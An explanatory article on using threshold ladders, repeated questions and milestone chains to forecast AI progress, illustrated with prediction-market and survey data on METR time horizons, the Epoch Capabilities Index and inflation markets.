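# Threshold ladders and question series for tracking AI progress

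## What threshold ladders, repeated questions and milestone chains are

Threshold ladders, question series and milestone chains are sets of linked forecasting questions. People use them to track AI progress because most of what they want to know is a quantity or a date, such as how long a task an AI model will be able to finish by December, how much computation the largest training run will use, or what year some capability will arrive. Several linked questions give much more information about a quantity or date than a single yes-or-no question, which addresses only one point in the range of possible answers.

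A *threshold ladder* is a set of questions about one metric on one date that differ only in the threshold the metric has to exceed. Each question is a *rung*. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, a website where people use play money to trade on the answers to questions. It covers the best score any model will hold at the end of the year on an index of general AI ability, with thresholds at every fifth point from 155 to 185. Traders buy and sell the ranges between thresholds, called *brackets*. The chance of landing between 170 and 175 is the chance of passing 170 minus the chance of passing 175, so the brackets carry the same information as the rungs.

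A *question series* is one question that forecasters answer more than once. In a *fixed-event series*, the target date stays the same. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with unusually good records. In the summer of 2025 it asked the panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale, and it asked again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts who answered both times. In a *rolling series*, the target date moves later each time the question is asked. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, runs a yearly survey of this kind. It collected forecasts for 2025 and then a new set for 2026, as the AI Futures Project announced in *Forecast how AI will progress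 in 2026*.

A *milestone chain* is a set of questions on the dates of events that forecasters expect to happen in order. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first general one will. It defines each by a list of tests, and the second list is harder. On 20 June 2026, the community's middle estimate was 23 June 2028 for the weaker system and February 2033 for the stronger. A related form, the *date ladder*, is a set of questions on whether one event will happen by each of several dates. It works like a threshold ladder, with dates in place of values of a metric.

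### What a single question leaves out

Suppose Ana and Ben each give a 50% chance that some future model will manage software tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. Ana is fairly confident and puts 80% of her probability between about 10 and 25 hours, while Ben is less certain and spreads the same 80% from about 4 to 60 hours. A single question at 16 hours doesn't show this difference, but a second rung at 32 hours does. If both forecasts are bell curves centred on 16 hours, measured in doublings, Ana gives the 32-hour rung 2% and Ben gives it 25%. A rung at 8 hours would also show the difference, with Ana at 98% and Ben at 75%.

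This difference matters, for example, to a company deciding whether to prepare for a 32-hour model. Ana would put the chance at one in fifty and Ben at one in four, but the company would have no reason to think they disagree if it saw only their answers to the 16-hour question.

A single rung is even less informative when its answer is nearly certain. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is a long list of separate questions, including whether the measure in Ana and Ben's example will pass 20 hours during the year. In mid-June 2026 traders put the probability at 96%. They expected more than 20 hours, but nobody can tell from that price whether they expected 25 or 100.

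### Reading a ladder

Ana and Ben each hold a *probability distribution*, which spreads 100% over all the values the outcome might take. Hardly anyone writes one out in full. A ladder samples it at a few points, and a forecaster can fill in the rest from those.

The same distribution can be read in several ways. The *exceedance probability* is the probability that the metric ends above a given threshold, which is what a forecaster estimates at each rung. The *cumulative distribution* gives, for every value, the probability that the outcome is at or below that value, so at any one threshold the two probabilities add up to 100%. A *quantile* is the value that corresponds to a given cumulative probability. For example, a quarter of the probability lies below the 25% quantile. The *median* is the 50% quantile, and the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it.

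Surveys often ask for quantiles directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a strict definition: a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave 2039 as the 25% quantile, 2050 as the median and 2065 as the 75% quantile. Half of the probability therefore lies between 2039 and 2065. (All of this is conditional on the thing happening before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%.)

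The table shows four cuts from the Manifold ladder, each read in every direction. The first four columns of figures use prices from 25 March 2026, and the last uses prices from 19 April. Both sets of prices were scaled so that the eight brackets add up to 100%.

| Rung (index score) | Exceedance probability | Cumulative probability | As a quantile | Bracket that starts here | Exceedance probability, 19 April |
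|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 83% | 17% | 17% quantile | 165 to 170: 21% | 90% |
| 170 | 62% | 38% | 38% quantile | 170 to 175: 29% | 72% |
| 175 | 33% | 67% | 67% quantile | 175 to 180: 19% | 45% |
| 180 | 14% | 86% | 86% quantile | 180 and up: 14% | 19% |

Take the row for 175. Traders gave a 33% chance that the year's best score would end above it, hence 67% that it would not, which makes 175 the 67% quantile of their forecast. The 19% in the next column is 33% minus the 14% on the rung above. The median has no row of its own. The cumulative probability is 38% at 170 and 67% at 175, so it passes 50% somewhere in between. (One wrinkle: Manifold's outermost brackets are "<155" and "≥185", so a score exactly on an edge counts upwards. For an index that people quote in whole points, a question writer has to settle this in advance.)

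The last column shows the direction of change, which asking the question once cannot. Manifold had the 175 rung at 33% on 25 March and at 45% twenty-five days later, and the other three rungs had risen as well. The median was in the bracket from 170 to 175 on both dates, so a reader who checked only that would have missed the movement. The movement is somewhat informative, but fewer than thirty people had traded in this market by April. Because its bracket probabilities must add up to 100%, a single determined buyer of the bracket from 175 to 180 could have raised the three lower rungs.

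### The metrics

Most questions in this field rely on a few measurements published or estimated by METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that study AI capabilities and trends.

METR's *time horizon* expresses an AI model's ability as a length of task. METR times people completing a suite of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Both horizons measure human time, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes or run all night. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes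 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

On 8 May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best figure had been about an hour and a half on 20 April, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey in which the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Most of the predicted rise had happened before the survey closed on 11 May. On 20 November METR published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, so comparisons between horizons from before and after it need care.

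Figures for the 50% horizon are less certain than they look in a chart. METR (2026) has said that its results grow more sensitive to analysis choices as models run out of sufficiently hard test tasks, and that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Some higher figures in circulation are not METR measurements. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index. Naam thinks such figures mislead about daily work, and cites company data in which models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Even if he is right, a ladder on METR's horizon is still sound as a forecast of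 METR's measurements, though not of performance in daily work.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the subject of the ladder above, combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, each bracket in the Manifold ladder is about one doubling wide, and the four rungs from 165 to 180 span a factor of eight in time horizon. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so a model's value can shift when data on other models come in.

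Small shifts of this kind have already occurred. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October 2026 Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. With two months of the year left, the ladder's 165 rung was therefore close to certain. Only a downward revision could undo it, since the market settles on Epoch's scores as they stand at the end of December.

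*FrontierMath*, Epoch's benchmark of difficult, original mathematics problems, shows how quickly a ladder can run out of useful thresholds. Its hardest problems are in Tier 4. When Manifold opened its list for 2026, it recorded that the best scores on 21 December 2025 were 40.7% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 18.8% on Tier 4. A threshold of 80% on Tier 4 must have looked ambitious then, but by mid-June traders put the chance of reaching it at 98.9%. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model. This is the developer's own figure, but it leaves almost no room for new thresholds.

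*Training compute* is the amount of computation used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The Manifold list has a rung at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five hundred times the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so the question depends on whether Epoch will *estimate* that some training run has passed the mark. Forecasters therefore have to predict Epoch's estimates as well as the compute that companies actually use.

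### Who runs such questions

The organisations differ mainly in what they ask people to put up, and that affects the shape in which the answers arrive.

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, and its forecasters work for points and reputation. On a question about a number or a date, they enter a full probability distribution, so each such question works as a ladder that gives a probability for any threshold. The two general-AI questions have drawn about 1,700 and 1,900 forecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the American policy research organisation RAND, also pools volunteers' forecasts without bets, on questions of interest to policymakers.

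On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Manifold uses play money. Anyone can write a question there, which explains both its wide choice of AI questions and the thin trading in some of them. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which settles trades in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, use real money. These sites usually split a ladder into separately priced contracts, one for each rung or bracket.

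The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Digest run surveys. Every month, the institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, "superforecasters" (the people with good records mentioned above) and members of the general public, so it can compare forecasts between groups as well as over time. Anyone can take AI Digest's survey, and its organisers rank the participants afterwards. The 2025 leaderboard had 413 people. The organisers summarise the answers to each question as the median of the forecasters' medians. According to the AI Futures Project, that figure was about right on benchmark scores for 2025, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. It doesn't show how wide the forecasts were, so a survey full of Anas would produce the same number as a survey full of Bens. Manifold's market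 on the capabilities index copies its question from the 2026 edition of AI Digest's survey, so the two methods can be compared on one metric.

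## How a ladder's probabilities become a full distribution

A ladder gives probabilities at only a few thresholds, so a forecaster who wants a full distribution must assume how probability is spread within each bracket and how far it extends beyond the top and bottom rungs. These assumptions barely affect the median, but they can change the probability of an extreme outcome many times over. The best evidence on this comes from economics, because Kalshi runs monthly ladders on US economic statistics and researchers can check the results against dozens of outcomes.

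### From prices to a distribution

Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, recovers distributions from Kalshi's contracts on the consumer price index (CPI), the main US measure of inflation. Each contract pays one dollar if the index rises by more than a given threshold in a given month, such as 0.2% or 0.3%. Angelini treats the price of a contract as the exceedance probability at its threshold. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the thresholds in rising order, p(c) is the price at threshold c, and Y is the outcome, then

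p(cⱼ) ≈ P(Y > cⱼ)

Suppose that contracts at 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% cost 70, 40 and 15 cents. Subtracting each price from the one before it gives the probability of the bracket between them:

P(cⱼ < Y ≤ cⱼ₊₁) = p(cⱼ) − p(cⱼ₊₁)

This puts 30% between 0.2% and 0.3%, and 25% between 0.3% and 0.4%. Of the two remaining open-ended brackets, the bottom one gets 1 − p(c₁), which is 30%, and the top one gets the price of the highest rung, which is 15%.

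To calculate an average, Angelini gives each bracket a single representative value, m. For a closed bracket this is the midpoint, so 0.25% and 0.35% here. An open bracket has no midpoint, so he assumes it is about as wide as its neighbour, which gives 0.15% at the bottom and 0.45% at the top. With πⱼ for the probability of bracket j, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = Σ πⱼmⱼ

σ = √( Σ πⱼ(mⱼ − μ)² )

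In the example, the mean is 0.275% and the standard deviation is 0.104 percentage points. If the ladder has a rung at the relevant threshold, the tail probability can be read from its price without averaging. For instance, the 15-cent price at the 0.4% rung implies a 15% chance of inflation above 0.4%.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) apply the same subtraction to the interest rate that the Federal Reserve sets. In July 2025 the contract for a rate above 4.00% after the December meeting last traded at 40 cents and the one for above 4.25% at 22 cents, so they put the probability of a rate above 4.00% but no higher than 4.25% at 18%. When a contract doesn't trade on a given day, they use its last price. Old prices can leave neighbouring rungs out of order, so both papers also need a repair rule. The same problem comes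 up with panels and linked markets. Replacing the last trade with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell made the forecasts worse, probably because those offers lie far apart on the outermost rungs.

The midpoint can also be wrong inside a closed bracket. The US government publishes monthly inflation to one decimal place. If a contract settles on the published figure, the bracket from 0.2% to 0.3% contains only one possible result, 0.3%, so a midpoint of 0.25% is 0.05 points too low. Angelini's implied means for headline CPI fell short of actual inflation by 0.049 points on average. Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because the shortfall for core CPI, which leaves out food and energy, was 0.026 points. Still, anyone building such a distribution should check which values the metric can take.

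### What the economic ladders got right

Angelini's main sample has 282 snapshots of headline CPI ladders, covering 46 monthly releases, and 240 snapshots of core CPI ladders, covering 39 releases. He took them at up to seven points between 30 days and one hour before each release. A typical ladder had only four or five brackets.

For headline CPI, the ladder's implied mean had a root mean square error (typical error, with extra weight on large misses) of 0.169 percentage points. Repeating the previous month's figure gave an error of 0.331, a three-month average 0.280 and a six-month average 0.274. For core CPI, the ladder's error was 0.118, slightly worse than the 0.114 and 0.111 of the two averages. Core inflation changes less from month to month, so traders have less room to improve on an average.

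Professional forecasts are harder to beat than last month's number. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts on the day of each release with Bloomberg's survey of economists, and its forecasts on the day of each Federal Reserve meeting with futures on the policy rate. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Quantity | Survey or futures | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
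|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline CPI | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core CPI | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve policy rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because they depend on one meeting. In September 2024 traders thought both a quarter-point and a half-point cut possible, and put more weight on the half point, which turned out to be right. Apart from that result, only the headline CPI forecasts beat the benchmark by a statistically significant margin, and the evidence for that is modest. Kalshi's forecasts were never significantly worse than the professionals'. The ladder also updates continuously and gives a whole distribution, whereas Bloomberg's survey gives one number shortly before the release.

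Angelini mainly studies the extra information in the distribution. He looked at what happened after a surprise, meaning a month when inflation differed from the median forecast in a Reuters poll of professionals. After an upward surprise, the Kalshi mean for the next release stayed close to the new Reuters median. The estimated effect on the gap between them was −0.023 with a standard error of 0.107, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the upper tail grew. With the Reuters median held fixed, an upward surprise of 0.1 points raised the probability of inflation above 0.3% by about 4.7 percentage points, and above 0.4% by about 4.2. These estimates are not very precise, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06 in a stricter test that allows for the small number of releases.

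The upper tail of a distribution can grow without changing the mean. If the three prices in the example ladder change from 70, 40 and 15 cents to 60, 40 and 25, the mean stays at 0.275%, but the chance of inflation above 0.4% rises from 15% to 25%.

Angelini then tested whether the tail was useful as a warning. Thirteen of the headline CPI releases in this test came in above 0.4%. One hour beforehand, the Reuters median and the Kalshi mean were each above 0.4% for eight of them. A rule that warned whenever the ladder's probability of exceeding 0.4% reached one half gave warning of ten, with one false alarm. Two more out of thirteen is weak evidence for the rule, though it is what one would expect if the tail carried real information.

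The tail probabilities were much less accurate at the low end. Angelini sorted the ladders into three groups by their probability of inflation above 0.4%. In the lowest group the average probability was 0.0%, yet inflation exceeded 0.4% in 20% of cases for ladders taken a week ahead, 16% a day ahead and 8% an hour ahead. Kalshi's prices can't go below one cent, so an average of zero suggests that many of these ladders had no active rung at 0.4%. If the highest rung is at 0.3%, the midpoint rule places the whole open bracket at 0.35% and none of it above 0.4%. The zero would then come from that rule and may not reflect what traders believed.

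Angelini tried other rules for the open and closed brackets. The estimated response of the 0.4% tail to a surprise was positive under every rule but ranged from 0.278 to 0.579, compared with 0.422 using midpoints.

### Two rungs on METR's time horizon

Many AI ladders have far fewer rungs than this. In late 2025 Nikola, a user of the forum LessWrong, informally polled METR's staff about the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. According to a comment repeating the results on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Twelve people answered the 16-hour question and ten answered the 32-hour one.

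These two numbers give three brackets: 32% up to 16 hours, 39% from 16 to 32, and 29% above 32. A forecaster can get a full distribution by assuming a shape and fitting it to both rungs. A natural scale is the number of doublings from one hour, because time horizons have grown by repeated doubling. On this scale, 16 hours is 4 and 32 hours is 5.

Two of the ladder's probabilities are enough to fit a normal curve, with time measured in doublings from one hour. If 68% of the probability lies above 16 hours, then 16 hours is 0.47 standard deviations below the centre. If 29% lies above 32 hours, then 32 hours is 0.55 standard deviations above it. The one doubling between them therefore covers 1.02 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.98 doublings and the centre is at 4.46 doublings, or 22 hours.

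A logistic curve looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has thicker tails. Each doubling of the threshold divides the odds of exceeding it by the same number. The odds of exceeding 16 hours are 68 to 32, or 2.13, and the odds of exceeding 32 hours are 29 to 71, or 0.41, so each doubling divides the odds by 5.2. The median is again 22 hours.

| Threshold | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Manifold traders, February 2026 |
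|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| 16 hours | 68% | 68% | 71% |
| 32 hours | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| 50 hours | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 7% | no rung |
| 128 hours | 0.5% | 1.5% | no rung |
| 256 hours | 0.015% | 0.29% | no rung |

The curves agree closely up to 64 hours, one doubling beyond the last rung. At 256 hours, the logistic curve gives about 1 chance in 350 and the normal curve about 1 in 6,700. The logistic probability falls by a factor of about five with every doubling, while the normal probability falls by a factor of five from 32 to 64 hours, then by twelve and thirty-two over the next two doublings. Nobody asked METR staff about 256 hours, so the poll can't show which curve is closer to what they believed. A Kalshi rung at 256 hours couldn't show this either, because both probabilities are below the one-cent minimum price.

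So the rungs determine the middle of the distribution, while the tails depend on the assumed curve. Spreading the 39% probability between 16 and 32 hours evenly across that range, without assuming a curve for the whole distribution, gives a similar median of 23 hours.

With only two rungs, the tail is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If one of the ten people who answered the 32-hour question had said 70% instead of 10%, the average would have been 35% instead of 29%. The normal curve's median would barely change, to 23 hours, but the probability of more than 64 hours would rise from 6% to 11%.

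The Manifold market has eighteen rungs between 6 and 50 hours, so we can use it to test how well a curve through two rungs predicts the others. A normal curve through its prices at 16 and 32 hours has a median of 21.5 hours. The curve is within three percentage points of thirteen of the other sixteen prices. At 50 hours, for example, it gives 6% and the market price is 5%.

The curve fits less well in the middle of the ladder, at the rungs for 21, 22 and 24 hours, where actual prices were 7 to 9 points below it. Taken literally, the prices imply a 20% probability for the three hours from 19 to 22 and only 7% for the six hours from 24 to 30. There is no obvious reason to believe that, and with about thirty traders, a few bets on particular rungs are a more likely cause. The smooth curve is probably a better guide here than the prices.

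Later events showed that low probabilities in the tail of such a curve offer little reassurance. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, argues that after the progress of February 2026 it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The author now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The normal curve through the poll gives a 1.3% probability to a horizon above 100 hours, and the logistic curve gives 2.6%.

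More data on past models wouldn't necessarily help in choosing a curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's measurements. All four fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

The poll's respondents answered on the condition that METR would report something comparable to its existing metric, and on average they gave that only about a 60% chance. The 22-hour median therefore covers only that 60% of their probability and leaves the other 40% unspecified. Multiplying their conditional forecast by 60% gives roughly a 17% chance that METR would report a comparable figure above 32 hours. Both rungs also lie at or beyond the limit of the older test suite, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are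 unreliable. The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 address this, but they also make it harder to decide what counts as comparable.

### Ten brackets on the doubling time

When a market has many brackets, its prices give the middle of the distribution without an assumed curve. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has ten brackets. It settles on the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of the record-setting horizons. Traders there say the line covers the twelve months before the latest record. In March 2026 the prices added up to 99%, so the table scales them to 100%.

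| Doubling time | Price | Scaled | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 3 months | 18% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3 to 3.5 | 18% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| 3.5 to 4 | 17% | 17.2% | 53.5% |
| 4 to 4.5 | 17% | 17.2% | 70.7% |
| 4.5 to 5 | 8% | 8.1% | 78.8% |
| 5 to 5.5 | 6% | 6.1% | 84.8% |
| 5.5 to 6 | 4% | 4.0% | 88.9% |
| 6 to 6.5 | 3% | 3.0% | 91.9% |
| 6.5 to 7 | 3% | 3.0% | 94.9% |
| over 7 months | 5% | 5.1% | 100% |

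The cumulative probability is 36.4% at 3.5 months and rises 17.2 points by 4 months. It reaches 50% after 13.6 of those points, which is 79% of the way across the bracket, so the median is about 3.9 months.

Angelini's rule centres the fastest open bracket on 2.75 months and the slowest on 7.25, which gives a mean of 4.2 months and a standard deviation of 1.25 months. Centring them on 2 and 10 months instead raises the standard deviation to 1.8. The mean stays at 4.2 because the two changes happen to cancel, and the median doesn't change.

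The bracket for under 3 months is the most important one for anybody worried about fast progress, and it holds almost a fifth of the probability. The 10% quantile lies somewhere inside it, so all a reader can conclude is that it is below 3 months. In terms of horizons, this covers a huge range. A doubling time of 3 months means four doublings in a year, which from the starting point of 4 hours and 49 minutes that traders used gives about 77 hours. A doubling time of 2 months means six, or about 308 hours. (The conversion is rough, because the settlement uses the whole line and not just its two ends.)

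One advantage of basing a ladder on doubling times rather than horizons is that doubling times are less sensitive to uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of 3.9 months, that is less than one bracket. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the distance between the poll's two rungs. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

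### Why a price is only roughly a probability

All of this treats a price as a probability. Angelini lists the conditions under which the two are exactly equal: traders don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and compete freely, and the market has no fees and plenty of trading. Real markets don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Traders' attitudes to risk can affect prices because a contract can work as insurance. Someone whose savings would suffer from high inflation might pay 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in that case, even if they think the chance is only 15%. If many people do this, the price overstates the probability. Diercks and colleagues looked for such distortions by checking where actual outcomes fell in the distributions that Kalshi's prices implied. If the distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, half below the median,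 and so on. The ladders for core CPI and the Federal Reserve's rate passed this test. Those for headline CPI and unemployment were borderline, mainly because low values occurred slightly more often than the prices implied, which fits the idea that traders overpay for protection against bad news.

Old prices and thin trading distort the tails in particular. Informed traders also have little reason to correct a slightly wrong price on a year-long question. A trader who is certain that a 95-cent contract will pay out makes five cents on it, which is an excellent return over a week but an ordinary one over a year.

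Manifold uses play money, so nobody can insure a career against AI there, and this kind of overpayment shouldn't arise. But a single user can have more influence on prices. In the doubling-time market, one user bet 12,000 units against a doubling time under 3 months, at a price of 7%. By March, when that price was 18%, total trading in the market had reached about 41,000 units.

### From monthly inflation to year-long AI questions

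The arithmetic of brackets and midpoints is the same for any metric, but evidence that the resulting forecasts are accurate for one metric applies less well to others.

Much of that evidence comes from busy markets close to the event. Kalshi's contracts on a single Federal Reserve meeting have reached a trading volume near 100 million, with professional firms quoting prices to both buy and sell, and Angelini's snapshots go back no more than 30 days. By contrast, Manifold's horizon ladder had about thirty traders and ten months to run. Active trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Angelini cites a working paper by Dudley and Magdaleno in which prediction markets on infectious disease did worse than simple baselines.

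The closest economic parallel to an AI question is Kalshi's ladders on inflation and growth over the whole of 2025. Diercks and colleagues found that the centres of these ladders were close to professional forecasts. In July 2025, for example, the median for growth was near the 1.4% that professionals expected. But for much of the year, Kalshi's traders put far more weight than surveyed professionals did on inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy. The traders may have overpaid for insurance against these outcomes, or amateurs and professionals may have really disagreed about how likely they were. One year's outcome can't show which. For an AI ladder, this suggests trusting the median and the rungs near it more than the outermost ones.

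Measurement error is a much smaller problem for inflation than for AI time horizons. Angelini calculated headline CPI inflation from a public database, and the results differed from Reuters' figures by an average of 0.001 percentage points. An error in METR's human completion times, however, could move a horizon past a whole rung. The distribution for the published number should therefore be wider than the one for the ability itself.

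A shortage of outcomes is the hardest problem to work around. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* at one point gave 57% to the bracket from 6 to 8 hours and only 13% to the one from 8 to 16, but the price of the 8-to-16 bracket later reached 92%. The early traders may have been badly wrong, or this may have been the roughly one time in eight that something priced at 13% happens. Different questions from the same year can help a little. The combined forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was too high on public concern, but the AI Futures Project reports that it was too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, so the errors were not all in one direction. But questions about one year are affected by the same surprises, and a single yearly ladder would take about 25 years to produce as many outcomes as there are in each of Angelini's three groups.

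## Where to set the thresholds, and how a ladder is scored

A yearly ladder produces only one outcome, so its writer has one chance to place the rungs where they will be informative. A rung is useful if forecasters are unsure how it will turn out and if it is far enough from its neighbours to have a different answer.

### How much a rung can tell

Write the result of a rung as 1 if the metric ends above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of a 1 is p, the variance of the result, which measures how uncertain it is, is

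p(1 − p)

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest at a probability of 50%, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%, and the same values apply at 30%, 10% and 2%. A 98% rung therefore has about a thirteenth of the variance of a 50% rung. If one forecaster gives 97% and another gives 99%, both will almost always be right, so the outcome is very weak evidence of which one knew more.

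Several rungs on Manifold's list of AI questions for 2026 lost most of their variance within months. The page shows only the twenty most likely answers, so a rung missing from a saved copy had a probability no higher than the last one shown.

| Rung for 2026 | 22 February | 19 April | 16 June | Variance in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon above 20 hours | 90% | 89% | 96% | 0.038 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, at least 80% | 72% or less | 86% | 99% | 0.010 |
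| FrontierMath Tier 4, at least 80% | 72% or less | 67% or less | 98.9% | 0.011 |

The Tier 4 rung was uncertain in April but almost uninformative eight weeks later. A rung for a METR horizon above 10 hours became uninformative even sooner. Manifold traders put it at 98.8% on 22 February, although the best measured horizon had been under five hours when the list opened about two months earlier. The 40-hour rung, which traders put at 72% that day, was the most informative of the three horizon rungs shown.

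Rungs with a nearly certain answer are still useful, because a government preparing for a rare outcome wants to know its probability even if that is 2%. But they are a poor way to compare forecasters, and they take as long to answer as the informative ones.

### Even steps and equal ratios

Evenly spaced rungs, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, suit a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%. They work less well near the top, because going from 90% to 95% halves the remaining errors, just as going from 80% to 90% does. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), allow for this. In January she expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of 2026, which would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. She guessed that the actual score would be nearer 80%, since progress probably slows as scores approach 100%. For a score that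 is already high, rungs at 80%, 90% and 95% make more sense.

Thresholds for a metric that grows by repeated doubling should be spaced by equal ratios. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it takes four months to go from 10 to 20 hours but about seventeen days to go from 100 to 110. A ladder with a rung every ten hours would therefore have long waits between the lowest rungs and many nearly identical questions at the top.

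Careful forecasters of such a metric tend to produce equal ratios anyway. Cotra's January quantiles for METR's 50% horizon were 15 hours at 20%, 24 hours at the median and about 40 hours at 80%, so each step is a factor of about 1.6. Her forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion, so the upper step was larger even as a ratio. Ratios don't work for metrics that can be negative, such as the gap between the shares of Americans who are optimistic and pessimistic about AI, which she forecast at −10 to +8 points.

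A writer can also derive the thresholds from a trend. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has edges at 6, 8, 12, 16 and 24 hours. The description matches these to doubling times of 9, 7, 5.3, 4.5 and 3.7 months, starting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours in early August 2025. If h₀ is the starting horizon, t the number of months that pass and d the doubling time, the horizon at the end is

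h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of 4.5 months and nearly thirteen months to run, this gives about 16 hours. The prices were spread well across the resulting brackets, at 4%, 8%, 32%, 36%, 16% and 5%. In Manifold's earlier market for February 2026, by contrast, the bracket from 8 to 16 hours was four times as wide as each of the four below it. It ended up with nearly all the probability, while those four finished with a combined half a percentage point.

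Equal steps on one scale can be very unequal on another. The brackets in Manifold's market on METR's doubling time are half a month wide. With the starting horizon that traders used, shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 6.5 raises the horizon after a year from about 16 hours to 17, but shortening it from 3 months to 2.5 raises it from 77 hours to 134. The brackets are therefore finest where progress is slow, and two or three more bracket edges below 3 months would have been more useful than the ones between 6 and 7.

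### Rungs near the expected quantiles

If a forecast of the metric already exists, a writer can place the rungs at its quantiles. The normal curve through the poll of METR's staff has its 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles at about 9, 15, 22, 31 and 52 hours. Rungs at these values would start with variances between 0.09 and 0.25. On a log scale, they are closer together near the median, where the probability is most concentrated.

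Manifold's eighteen-rung ladder on the same metric goes further, with thresholds at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours. On 1 February 2026 traders gave them 65%, 59%, 53%, 45% and 39%. All five questions have high variance, but METR can't measure a one-hour difference at that length. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every rung on the ladder, from 6 to 50 hours, is inside that interval. The market settles on METR's headline figure, so the one-hour rungs are still valid questions, but their outcomes would depend mostly on measurement noise.

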